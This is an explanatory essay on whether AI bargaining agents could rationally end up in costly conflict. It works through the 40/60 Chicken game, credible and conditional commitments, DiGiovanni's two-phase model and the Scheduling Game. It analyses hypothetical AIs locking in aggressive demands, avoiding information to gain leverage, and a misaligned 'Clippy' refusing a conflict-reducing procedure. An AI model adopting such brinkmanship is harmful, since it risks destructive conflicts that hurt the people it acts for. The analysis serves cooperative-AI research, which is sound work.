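# Whether AI bargainers would risk costly conflict: possible, rational or inevitable disagreement over demands

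## Demands, commitments and the cost of disagreement

Bargaining is how parties with partly opposed interests try to settle how much each gets of something they all want. Firms and unions bargain over wages, and states bargain over territory. As people delegate more bargaining to AI systems, these systems will sometimes negotiate with each other, and researchers have begun to ask whether they could end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off than a deal they could have made. This can happen even if neither system is stupid or hostile. A negotiator that can commit itself to a demand often gets a better deal, so both sides have a reason to commit. If both commit to demanding more than half, no division can satisfy them.

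*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes how AI bargainers may meet with different ideas of how to choose among the possible deals. Two companies each train a system to negotiate for them, separately and in advance, and then deploy the systems without coordinating.

### The 40/60 game

Suppose two AI agents, Alice and Bob, have 100 units of a resource to divide. Each makes a demand, which is the share it insists on. For simplicity, each can demand only 40 or 60. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. If both demand 60, their demands are incompatible and they fight, which destroys most of the resource and leaves each with 10. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

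| | Bob demands 40 | Bob demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Alice demands 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

Alice's best choice depends on Bob's. If he demands 40 she should demand 60, and if he demands 60 she should settle for 40, since 40 beats 10. Bob's position is the mirror image. Game theorists know this pattern as Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver wants to hold course if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other won't. (The fit is slightly loose. In textbook Chicken a driver who swerves does better when the other swerves too, whereas a demand of 40 pays 40 either way. The best replies are the same.)

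A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. If u_A(a, b) is Alice's payoff when she demands a and Bob demands b, the pair (a\*, b\*) is an equilibrium when u_A(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_A(a, b\*) for every possible demand a, and the equivalent condition holds for Bob. The 40/60 game has two equilibria without randomness, one in which Alice gets 60 and Bob gets 40, and one in which Bob gets 60 and Alice gets 40. In a third equilibrium, each agent demands 60 with probability 2/5, so they fight 16% of the time and each gets 40 on average.

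The 60–40 and 40–60 splits are also efficient, meaning that neither agent can get more without the other getting less. Two demands of 40 are safe, but they waste 20 units that one agent could have had without taking anything from the other. This is a bargaining problem because Alice and Bob share an interest in reaching one of the two efficient splits but disagree about which. Choosing between the splits by tossing a coin that both can see would give each of them 50 on average, and Stastny and colleagues regard this as the natural solution when the agents' positions are symmetric. When they aren't, there may be no such obvious choice. Even in the symmetric case, the coin helps only if the agents agree to abide by it before one of them insists on 60.

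The Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of failed cooperation, differs from the 40/60 game because its players have one obvious joint outcome to aim for and lack only a way to hold each other to it. Suppose two players get 50 each if both cooperate and 10 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 70 and leaves the other with nothing. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with 10. A binding contract to cooperate solves this problem. In the 40/60 game, the players still have to agree on a number to put in the contract, and an agent that can bind itself to a demand can use that power to force the number it wants.

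### Fearon's puzzle

Costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some other available outcome. If both agents demand 60, for example, each gets 10, and both would have preferred either efficient split, even the one that favours the opponent.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders who weigh the costs of war properly would still fight. He set aside two familiar explanations for why costly wars recur, that leaders are irrational and that they leave others to bear the costs. Unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake, a war always wastes something, so both sides would have done better to reach the same final division without it. This holds even when the winner considers the war well worth fighting.

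Fearon compares war with a settlement rather than with the status quo, against which war can look attractive. The lack of a world government, for instance, explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not, by itself, why two states would pass up a deal that both prefer to war. An adequate explanation has to include what kept them from finding or keeping that deal.

Two demands of 60 are wasteful ex post, but each may look reasonable ex ante, given what the agent knew when it chose. Suppose Alice thinks there is one chance in five that Bob will demand 60. Demanding 60 then brings her 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 on average, which is more than the certain 40 she could have otherwise. If Bob holds the same belief about her, he makes the same calculation, and they fight. Both calculated correctly but underestimated the chance that the other would demand 60. Whether a rational agent could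 hold such a belief about another rational agent is a harder question.

An agent that waits to learn the other's demand before making its own gives up the chance to influence that demand. DiGiovanni uses this point in *Taboo "equilibrium"* to explain why each side has a reason to commit while it is still uncertain. For example, if Alice waits until Bob has committed to 60, she avoids the fight but gets only 40.

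Fearon traced wars between rational states mainly to private information, which states have reasons to misrepresent, and to promises that states cannot bind themselves to keep. Advanced AI systems might overcome both obstacles. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton accepts that this is a reason for optimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but adds miscoordination as a separate cause, in which each party does its part in an efficient outcome but the parties choose different outcomes. For example, Alice holds out for a 60–40 split while Bob holds out for 40–60. Better ways to prove strength or keep promises don't remove this risk, because agents may still have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

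### The power to bind oneself

The idea that a party gains by restricting its own freedom goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Announcing that limit achieves little, since the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept or reject the $16,000 offer.

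A credible commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later conduct that the other party can verify. Bob has no reason to back down if he can't check Alice's vow, and little reason if she can break it at will. If Alice binds herself to demanding 60 and proves it before Bob has chosen, his best reply is to demand 40.

People find it hard to bind themselves firmly to a demand. Schelling gave the example of a buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, but he pointed out that the seller can get around this. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling also discussed union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so that the members won't let them accept less, and governments that rouse public opinion for the same purpose. In such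 cases, he noted, neither party can be entirely sure how strong the commitment is.

AI agents may have better tools for making commitments credible. Clifton suggests that an AGI could copy itself and let its counterpart inspect the copies until the counterpart understands which commitments are in place. Two AGIs could also build a successor system designed to carry out their treaty. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent cooperation failures between powerful AI systems, gives the more modest example of an AI that deploys subagents under auditable instructions. Schelling had already described a human version, a bargaining agent whose instructions are visible to the other side and very hard to change. With software, the other side might also be able to check the instructions directly and verify that the agent will follow them.

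Inspectable code also makes conditional commitments practical. In a conditional commitment, or program, a party's action depends on what the other party has committed to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an AI could commit to cooperate if and only if the other player has committed to the same rule, and two such players would cooperate safely. People write conditional contracts too, but they can't read the procedure the other side will use to decide.

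We can only guess how much of this will work in future systems, and Clifton gives several reasons for doubt. Designing a transparent successor may take time that an agent under competitive pressure doesn't have. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can scrutinise one another, and verifying very complex agents may take a lot of resources even for advanced systems. Even if agents do become transparent, the transparency that allows cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also lets Alice commit to demanding 60. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* raises the possibility that transparency makes aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more tempting.

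### DiGiovanni's two-phase model

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes in general terms how agents with such tools might deal with each other. They could be contesting computing power, the terms of a legal settlement, or the contents of the document that specifies how a jointly trained successor AI should behave. The model divides the encounter at a time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to.

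The agents bargain after T. Each credibly reports its demand and its outside option, which is what it will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource accordingly. Otherwise, they lock in their incompatible demands and each follows its outside option. In the 40/60 game, that means a fight, which is worth 10 to each agent.

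By this stage the agents' programs determine the outcome. DiGiovanni gives a deliberately simple example for Alice. If her program can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in to a firm demand, it demands everything. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if Bob's program won't agree. A program like this is more flexible than a fixed demand, and it doesn't simply concede to whoever committed first.

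Agents therefore make most of their strategic choices before T. An agent can commit in stages. It might rule out ever accepting less than half while leaving the rest of its program open, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor. Early partial commitments let it shape the other agent's incentives while it can still think about what else to commit to.

A bargainer can also open or close information channels, such as a server that both sides trust, through which it would learn what the other has committed to. Closing one can be an advantage. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet make it binding. Bob might rush to commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects Alice to act differently once she learns of it. If she makes sure she can't learn of it, he has no reason to rush. Schelling had noticed the same advantage in a party who is known to be out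 of reach of messages. But Bob may close his channel too, and then neither can adjust to the other.

DiGiovanni uses "preparation" to mean everything else an agent might do before T, including thinking longer about possible strategies and building better ways to make or check commitments.

The model makes the strong assumptions that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. Only two agents meet at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part. The model also leaves out the choices of human developers. DiGiovanni grants that real agents will have secrets and imperfect commitments, but doubts that this changes which remedies look most promising. The assumptions are also useful for studying rational conflict because they rule out the two causes that Fearon considered most important, so any conflict that remains must have another cause.

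DiGiovanni makes fewer assumptions than is usual in game theory. The agents need not maximise expected utility or share a decision theory (a general rule for choosing under uncertainty). Their abilities can change over time, and they can commit at different times and in stages, learning about each other in between. They don't need to be able to read each other's source code or rewrite themselves in fine detail. The model leaves open whether one agent can force the other to verify a commitment.

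DiGiovanni most emphasizes another omission, which is that the agents may have badly calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments before T and may fail to coordinate on a Nash equilibrium. In the 40/60 game, a pair of fixed demands of 60 is not an equilibrium, because each agent would rather have demanded 40. Assuming that Alice and Bob play one of the two equilibria without randomness therefore rules out conflict from the start.

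Because the model is so general, it can show how a conflict might come about but not how likely one is. It also omits reputation and developers, either of which might restrain a greedy agent.

### Commitments that cross in transit

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of how bargaining can go wrong. Two AIs can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each can verify the other's demand only some time after it is locked in. Both may therefore lock in 60% before either sees the other's demand.

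Schelling described nearly the same accident with letters. He imagined a culture in which a certain oath makes any offer final. When news travels instantly, the first firm offer wins, because the other party can only accept it or get nothing. But if the two bargain by post and the oath binds from the moment of signature, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then no sale is possible.

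Suppose that in the 40/60 game Alice locks in a demand for 60 at noon, and verifying a commitment takes an hour. At 12:30 Bob has seen no commitment from her, and he locks in 60 himself. He verifies her commitment at 1:00, and she verifies his at 1:30. T arrives after that, and each gets 10, even though neither lied or hid any strength and both commitments worked as designed. If Bob could have verified Alice's commitment at once, he would have demanded 40 and she would have got her 60.

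The delay doesn't make the clash certain, because Schelling's letter-writers know before they sign that their letters may cross, and an agent that thought a crossing likely enough would demand 40. The Center also considers an apparent fix, in which each AI commits to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. It doubts this would always work, because an AI may fear that its counterpart will see the escape clause and exploit it. If Bob knows that Alice will lower her demand to 40 whenever it clashes with his, he can demand 60 at no risk.

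## What "possible", "rational" and "inevitable" each claim

Two agents who each commit before learning of the other's commitment can end up fighting, but this doesn't show that the risk was rational or that the fight was inevitable. DiGiovanni makes this distinction in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026). He asks why two AIs with fully credible conditional commitments and no problems of private information wouldn't always make compatible demands. He considers several ways they might guarantee this and argues that each can fail. He adds that this is a weaker claim than saying that miscoordination, or risking costly conflict, is "inevitable or rational". Both of the stronger claims seem false to him.

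### Clashing demands and costly outcomes

Costly conflict is an outcome, distinct from the incompatible demands that can lead to it. The 40/60 game hides this difference because its rules turn every pair of demands for 60 into a fight. In DiGiovanni's two-phase model, agents whose demands clash may leave the resource alone. That still counts as costly conflict if both agents would have preferred some split, but it may harm them far less than a war.

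The Center on Long-Term Risk describes simulated conflict as a way to further weaken the link between incompatible demands and costly conflict. Agents commit to bargain as they would have anyway, but if bargaining fails, they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of waging a real one. Suppose Alice and Bob both demand 60, and the simulation gives each an even chance of winning all 100 units. Each then gets 50 on average instead of 10, although their demands are still incompatible.

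Only choices can be rational, and neither agent alone chooses a fight. Alice and Bob each choose a demand, and the two demands together lead to the fight. So calling conflict "rational" makes sense only if it means that an agent can rationally accept the risk of conflict when choosing its demand. DiGiovanni accordingly writes of *risking* costly conflict.

Costly conflict is possible if nothing in the agents' abilities or rationality rules it out. Risking it is rational if an agent with reasonable beliefs could choose to do so. Conflict is inevitable if it happens whatever reasonable beliefs the agents hold. "Rational" and "inevitable" have other uses, but these working definitions are enough to show what evidence each claim needs.

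| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible demands are possible | One consistent example in which capable, rational agents make them | A proof that such agents always make compatible demands |
| Costly conflict is possible | One such example in which the clash also leaves every agent worse off than a deal would have | A proof that such agents never clash, or that every clash still ends efficiently |
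| Risking incompatible demands is rational | A reasonable belief under which a demand that might clash is the best choice | A proof that under every reasonable belief some demand that cannot clash is better |
| Risking costly conflict is rational | A reasonable belief under which such a demand is best even after counting the cost of conflict | A proof that under every reasonable belief some choice without that risk is better |
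| Incompatible demands are inevitable | A proof that agents make them under every reasonable set of beliefs | One example of reasonable agents whose demands are compatible |
| Costly conflict is inevitable | A proof that every reasonable set of beliefs leads to it | One example of reasonable agents who avoid it, through compatible demands or a harmless fallback |

A single example can show that conflict is possible or that it isn't inevitable, and the 40/60 game provides one of each. If Alice and Bob each see a one-in-five chance that the other will demand 60, both demand 60 and they fight. If Alice expects Bob to demand 40 and Bob expects her to demand 60, they reach the 60–40 split. Conflict between rational agents is therefore possible but not inevitable, as long as the beliefs in both examples are reasonable. The claims about rationality are harder to establish because they depend on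 what makes a belief reasonable.

A result can also settle a claim about conflict without settling the matching claim about demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk summarises strategies that guarantee each agent at least its least preferred trade outcome, provided the agents are mutually transparent and all use such strategies. In the 40/60 game, that outcome is worth 40. The agents could still make incompatible demands, but they would no longer risk a payoff of 10.

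### How much a possibility claim grants

A clash is obviously possible if Alice may be foolish or a hardware fault may garble her demand. The claim that conflict is possible becomes interesting when the agents are assumed to be highly capable. DiGiovanni has in mind agents that can bind themselves credibly and avoid clear failures of rationality. If even they can clash, then more intelligence and better commitment devices don't guarantee peace by themselves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) makes a similarly modest claim, that agents in games such as Chicken may fail to coordinate on an efficient outcome.

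Assuming that the AIs have further abilities can rule out a clash. If each AI could perfectly foresee the other's demand, they would never both demand 60, because each would rather demand 40 when the other demands 60. Anyone who denies that a clash is possible therefore has to name the further ability or reasoning that would prevent it, and show that both AIs would have it.

### When a risk counts as rational

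Alice thinks Bob will demand 60 with probability q. Her expected payoff is 60(1 − q) + 10q = 60 − 50q if she demands 60, and 40 if she demands 40. Demanding 60 is therefore better when q is below 2/5, worse when it is above 2/5, and equally good when it equals 2/5.

In the most lenient sense of "rational", a choice is rational if it is best under some belief. Demanding 60 is rational in this sense because Alice might be sure that Bob will demand 40, and it doesn't matter how she came to be sure.

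An example in DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) shows how little this test requires. A misaligned AI called Clippy faces an aligned one called Friendly, and could agree to a procedure that would spare them both the worst kind of conflict. Clippy is very confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure, and doesn't think conflict would be so bad. It also expects Friendly to demand more once the procedure protects them both. Given these beliefs, Clippy's best choice is to refuse, and it does. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident, but notes that this needs a separate argument.

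That argument would matter under the stricter meaning in the table, which requires the belief itself to be reasonable, so that the agent's evidence and sound reasoning don't rule it out. Alice's demand of 60 would be rational in this sense if she could reasonably believe that q is 2/5 or less. Two people could agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about whether she is rational, because they disagree about what her evidence allows her to believe about Bob.

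The strictest meaning is that rationality requires taking the risk. Every reasonable value of q would then have to be below 2/5, and an agent in Alice's place who demanded 40 would be making a mistake. Rationality requires defection in this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma without binding contracts, because defecting is the better choice whatever a player believes about the opponent.

The 40/60 game can't work like this between agents who know each other to be rational. Suppose rationality required a demand of 60, and both agents knew it. Alice would then be certain that Bob will demand 60, and her best reply would be 40, so rationality couldn't require her to demand 60. The argument fails if Alice has solid evidence that this particular Bob will yield, in which case she may well have to demand 60 to be rational. But that evidence is specific to Bob, and it doesn't make a clash likely, since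 it suggests he will yield.

### Bob's gamble

DiGiovanni says the claim that risking costly conflict is rational seems false, yet he describes a case in which Bob may choose to risk it. Bob can look at Alice's program on a trusted server before he commits. This eliminates the risk of conflict but makes a worse deal more likely, because Alice has a reason to demand more from a counterpart who looks. Or Bob can commit without looking, which gets him a better deal if Alice agrees but risks conflict if she doesn't. DiGiovanni writes that Bob might prefer not to look, depending on his values, his risk tolerance and his beliefs about how likely he is to win the conflict.

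DiGiovanni's position is consistent if "rational" means that rationality requires the risk. A Bob who dreaded conflict more, or rated his chances in one lower, would look first, and nothing in the argument makes him less rational. If "rational" meant only that some belief permits the risk, the Bob who takes it would be an example of what DiGiovanni thinks false. DiGiovanni would also be wrong to call his own claim the weaker one, since his argument would already include the claim he rejects.

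DiGiovanni never defines the word, so this is an interpretation, but his earlier essay supports it. In the comments, he says he does his research partly to learn how much could go wrong "even when AGIs rationally follow their incentives". He would have little reason to wonder about that if he thought no rational AI would run the risk.

He could instead mean that *reasonable* beliefs never permit the gamble. That fits poorly with *Taboo "equilibrium"*, where he argues that an AI's data about its counterpart, even combined with constraints on reasonable starting assumptions, would leave open what it should believe. The 2023 essay more cautiously refers to agents with "sufficiently extreme preferences or priors", and an extreme prior need not be a reasonable one. The remark doesn't settle how ordinary an agent could be and still take Bob's gamble.

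### What would make conflict inevitable

In game theory, a proof that conflict is inevitable would normally cover every equilibrium of a game. No such proof is possible for the 40/60 game, because nobody fights in two of its three equilibria. Even a proof that covers every equilibrium may show only that each carries some chance of conflict. In the equilibrium with random demands, for example, that chance is 16%. Such a proof also applies only to agents who play an equilibrium, and DiGiovanni doubts that AI bargainers would.

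By the table's definition, which doesn't rely on equilibrium, conflict is inevitable only if the agents end up in it under every reasonable set of beliefs. Conflict isn't inevitable in DiGiovanni's example, because a cautious enough Bob looks at the server first. He may get a worse deal as a result, but he avoids conflict.

Some results show only that agreement can't be guaranteed, though they may sound like proofs that disagreement is inevitable. In an abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's publications list, Stastny and colleagues report that policies able to adapt to different norms cooperate significantly more. They also report that adapting can't eliminate bargaining failure entirely, which they attribute to a "fundamental tradeoff" between exploitability and cooperative robustness. If they are right, no agent can be both safe from exploitation and sure of a deal with every counterpart,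 but many pairs of agents might still reach a deal every time they met.

### Small risks over many encounters

"Inevitable" can also mean that conflict will happen sooner or later. Suppose every encounter between AI bargainers carries a chance p of costly conflict. One encounter passes peacefully with probability 1 − p, and n encounters all pass peacefully with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one conflict is therefore

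1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each encounter has an independent 1% chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict in 100 encounters is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It reaches 50% at around 69 encounters and 95% at around 299. For any fixed chance per encounter above zero, it approaches 100% as the encounters continue.

The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and that p stays the same throughout. AI systems might break both assumptions. Developers can run many copies of one system, and if the same two deterministic programs met 100 times in identical circumstances, they would clash either every time or never. The chance of at least one conflict would then stay at 1%, although the expected number of conflicts would still be one, as it is for independent encounters. Learning could also lower p. If p started at 1% and halved after each encounter, the chance of ever having a conflict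 would stay below 2%, however many encounters followed.

DiGiovanni's argument doesn't give a value for p, which depends on how often demands clash and how often those clashes lead to costly conflict. If agents made incompatible demands in 10% of encounters, and some fallback prevented costly conflict in nine in ten of those, p would be 1%.

### Possible and likely

A proof that rational agents can clash would not show how often they do. Suppose one agent in ten is confident enough to demand 60, and agents meet at random. Both sides then demand 60 in 1% of encounters. If half of all agents are that confident, both sides do so in 25%. Conflict is possible in both populations, and the confident agents may be rational to risk it in either one.

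In 2023, DiGiovanni defended the possibility of catastrophic conflict between smart agents, though he expected them to avoid it for the most part. He also didn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand. But he rejected the arguments he had met for expecting peace as overconfident. One commenter objected that an AI might moderate its demands because it knew the other's source code, or because it thought most agents would accept only a roughly fair division. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important, but replied that he was answering the claim that AGIs in high-stakes bargaining would "always" avoid catastrophic conflict, which needs a stronger argument.

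DiGiovanni argues against the claim that *virtually* all capable agents would coordinate, because he thinks that demanding a solution to literally every bargaining problem sets the bar too high. This claim is harder to refute than a literal "always", which a single counterexample would defeat. A clash in one encounter out of a billion wouldn't be enough. He needs a more than negligible share of agents to have the beliefs and values that make risking conflict attractive. He offers reasons to expect this, such as the great variety of possible minds, but doesn't estimate the share. His case that conflict is possible is therefore stronger than his case that it is likely enough to worry about.

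In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk takes a similar position on one remedy, safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Simulated conflict is one example. The Center agrees that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without anyone's intervention, but it considers this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", because AIs or the humans overseeing them might mistakenly lock out the option. It still thinks work on SPIs is worthwhile because the conflicts they could prevent are so large. If a conflict would be bad enough, cutting its probability from 2% to 1% can matter a great deal.

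## Why conditional commitments do not guarantee compatible demands

A fixed demand of 60 is risky because it stays at 60 whatever the other agent does. Agents that can make conditional commitments have a better option. For example, Bob could use a program that demands 60 if Alice demands 40, and 40 if she demands 60. This is his best reply to either of her fixed demands, and it avoids conflict in both cases. Conditional commitments can therefore help bargainers reach compatible demands, though this example doesn't show that they always would.

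Conditional programs solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite one that McAfee described in 1984, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. But in a bargaining problem, two identical programs would have to specify the same split, which is what the agents disagree about.

DiGiovanni considers what Bob could do to avoid making a demand that is incompatible with Alice's. He could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, or he could choose without looking but submit a program that backs down if their demands clash. (They might also choose compatible demands because they reason alike, but that is a separate matter.) Either precaution would make a fight less likely if Alice's behaviour stayed the same, but each gives her a reason to demand more.

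### Looking before choosing

If Bob reads Alice's program on a trusted server before he commits, he can fit his demand to hers and avoid a fight. But Alice can anticipate this and add a clause that raises her demand if he accessed the server before locking in his own program. She reasons that he probably looked in order to fit his program to her demands, and is therefore likely to concede. This makes a high demand safer for her than it would be if he hadn't looked.

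We can use the 40/60 game to see how much depends on this clause. Say Bob thinks that Alice will settle for 40 with probability s if he commits blind, and with probability t if he looks first. For simplicity, her program reacts to nothing else. If he looks, he can give the best reply to whatever he finds, so he gets 60 when she demands 40 and 40 when she demands 60. That is worth 40 + 20t on average. A blind demand of 60 is worth 10 + 50s. Committing blind is therefore better when

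50s − 20t > 30.

If looking makes no difference to Alice's demand, then s = t and the condition becomes 30s > 30, which no probability satisfies. Bob should then look, because the information has no downside for him. If he is sure she demands 60 from anyone who looks, then t = 0, and he does better blind whenever s is above 3/5. If t is 1/2, s must be above 4/5. To justify not looking, Bob has to think that Alice is considerably softer on an opponent who didn't look, not just that she is soft.

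Bob decides whether to look before he has read Alice's program, so his decision can depend on his guess about her clause but not on the clause itself. If he guesses that she has included it, he may stay away from the server and blindly commit to 60, and she may end up in a fight. Leaving the clause out wouldn't prevent this. Whatever he has decided, the clause gets her 60 instead of 40 if he looked and then concedes, and makes no difference if he didn't look. Promising Bob a good deal for looking would help only if he could learn of the promise separately, before he saw her demands.

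Bob may have good reason to keep such a separate channel open. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice has committed to take part in a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if Bob's program meets certain conditions. DiGiovanni isn't convinced that Bob would ignore all such offers in order to "move first", because it isn't clear why he should expect to lose by responding to that kind of information. DiGiovanni's argument gives Bob a reason to avoid learning what Alice demands, but not to avoid learning anything at all about her program.

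### If Alice cannot tell that Bob looked

Alice's clause works only if her program can detect whether Bob read it before locking in his own program. DiGiovanni's two-phase model includes this among the facts that a program might take into account. A trusted server could log who read what and when, but there would be no such record if Alice published her program openly.

Alice must also believe that if Bob looked, he will probably concede. Looking is only evidence of this, since he might have looked out of curiosity and still hold firm. DiGiovanni calls looking a "crude proxy" and suggests that Alice might be able to condition directly on whether Bob chose his program in response to her demands. That would be more reliable, but she would need to know more about how he made his choice.

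If Alice can't write a program that responds to Bob's looking, DiGiovanni suggests that she monitor the server herself and, once Bob has accessed it, lock in a program that always makes high demands. He thinks this would have the same strategic consequences. But Alice would then have to detect the look herself. She must also still be uncommitted when Bob looks, so he can't have read her final program. If Bob notices that she hasn't committed yet, he might lock in a demand for 60 before she reacts.

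If neither Alice nor her program can detect whether Bob looks, the argument fails. Her demand can't depend on something she can't observe, so s equals t and Bob does best by looking. She may guess that he will and so lock in 60. He then reads her program and takes 40. Bob would like to be known as someone who doesn't look, but if he could prove that he had closed his channel, Alice could tell lookers from non-lookers after all. Without such proof, he gets the worse deal, but they don't fight.

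Secret looking removes Bob's reason to keep himself ignorant, but it still doesn't guarantee peace. One agent has to commit before the other can read anything final, and the agent that commits first gets the 60, so both have a reason to hurry. If verification takes time, both may lock in 60 before either can see the other's program, as in the example from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### Looking without giving way

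An updateless agent follows the policy that seemed best before it received some piece of information, even after receiving it. If Bob were updateless and demanding 60 had been his best policy beforehand, he could read in Alice's program that she demands 60 and still demand 60 himself. Alice would then be wrong to infer that Bob will concede if he looks at her program.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni considers it a big assumption that an agent could decide this way and also prove it to others. Using new information works well in almost every other situation, so other agents may doubt that Bob would disregard it. DiGiovanni still grants that updatelessness might prevent commitments that are merely ill-considered. For example, an agent that had overlooked some impartial way of dividing the resource could still adopt it later.

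Updatelessness doesn't remove the conflict of interest, however. If Alice and Bob both disregard what they learn about each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. The more each expects the other to yield, the more reason it has to hold out for 60, and nothing ensures that they start from the same expectations.

### Backing down when demands clash

Bob could instead stay away from the server and make his program cautious. In DiGiovanni's general form, a "first-order" program sets an initial demand, and the full program lowers that demand if it would clash with Alice's.

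Alice responds with a clause that demands more from programs built this way. She has to detect how Bob's program works, but she doesn't need to know how he came to choose it. Her program could read his code, or run it against a mock opponent that demands 60 and see whether it gives in. She also needs to assume less about Bob than she did with the server. There, Bob would probably concede if he looked, but a program that always lowers its demand after a clash has to concede.

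Bob then faces much the same choice as before. If Alice's program exploits flexible programs, a flexible one gets him 40. A flat demand of 60 gets him 60 if her program would rather settle than fight, and 10 if it wouldn't. He does better with the flat demand if he thinks the chance that she settles is above 3/5. (Renegotiation programs avoid this particular trap, because they change course only against an opponent that hasn't raised its demands in response.)

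This argument also fails if Alice's program can't distinguish a flexible program from one that always demands 60. In that case, Bob never does worse by using the flexible program. Both programs get him 60 when Alice demands 40, but when she demands 60, the flexible program gets him 40 and the fixed demand gets him 10. Alice may still demand 60 because she expects most opponents to be flexible, but then Bob's program accepts 40 and there is no conflict.

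But Bob has to choose before he knows what Alice's program can do, so his choice depends on whether he *thinks* she can detect his caution. If each of them submits a flat 60 for fear of a clause that the other never wrote, they still fight.

### The Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example of such a clash in their 2024 paper on SPIs. Two people let their AI assistants, Alice and Bob, agree on a meeting time. There are three slots, and the meeting happens only if both assistants choose the same one. Alice's side prefers Slot 1 and Bob's prefers Slot 2, but both would rather meet in Slot 3 than not at all. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

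| | Bob: Slot 1 | Bob: Slot 2 | Bob: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob each submit a program at the same time. Each program receives the other's code as input and then chooses a slot. The players know all the payoffs, and the programs always do what they were written to do, so there is no bluffing and no broken promise. Two of the programs available to Bob are:

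- **Stubborn:** "Always Slot 2."
- **Yielding:** "If Alice's program is 'always Slot 1', choose Slot 1. Otherwise, choose Slot 2."

Alice has the same two programs with the slots reversed. Bob's yielding program is sensible because it gets him his favourite slot if Alice simply accepts Slot 2, and still gets him a meeting if she runs "always Slot 1". Only that exact program can exploit it.

Suppose Alice thinks Bob will submit the yielding program with probability q and the stubborn one otherwise. Her main options then have the following expected payoffs.

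| Alice's program | Against yielding Bob | Against stubborn Bob | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Slot 1 | 3 | 0 | 3q |
| Always Slot 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Her own yielding program | 0 | 1 | 1 − q |
| Always Slot 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A more sophisticated program wouldn't help her. Yielding Bob chooses Slot 2 against every program except "always Slot 1", and stubborn Bob chooses Slot 2 against every program, so any other program gets her at most 1. "Always Slot 1" therefore beats every other program when 3q > 1, or q > 1/3.

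Alice's yielding program does surprisingly badly against another yielding program. Each checks whether the other is the stubborn program, finds that it isn't, and chooses its own preferred slot. They end up choosing different slots, even though either would have yielded to the stubborn program.

Bob faces the same calculation as Alice. If each thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will yield, both submit the stubborn program. Alice chooses Slot 1, Bob chooses Slot 2, and both get 0, although Slot 3 would have given them 1 each. Neither program used its ability to read the other's code, and that ability caused the clash only because each agent thought the other might use it.

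DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, a set of strategies each of which is best by its user's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If β_A is the probability Alice assigns to each program Bob might submit, and U_A is her payoff, her program p_A must satisfy

E[U_A(p_A, p_B)] ≥ E[U_A(p, p_B)] for every program p she could have chosen,

where the expectation uses β_A for Bob's program p_B. The same condition applies to Bob with his own beliefs. The two stubborn programs aren't a Nash equilibrium, since Alice would have got 1 by accepting Slot 2.

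Subjective equilibrium is a weak requirement, but the beliefs in this example aren't absurd. Alice should insist on Slot 1 if she expects Bob to use the yielding program. Bob should use the yielding program if he thinks Alice will either insist on Slot 1 or accept Slot 2 outright. And Alice should accept Slot 2 outright if she expects Bob to be stubborn. Because each of these programs is a best reply to a belief about the others, the stubborn program is rationalizable, meaning that it is best under some belief consistent with everyone being rational and knowing it. Alice's evidence might still support a different belief.

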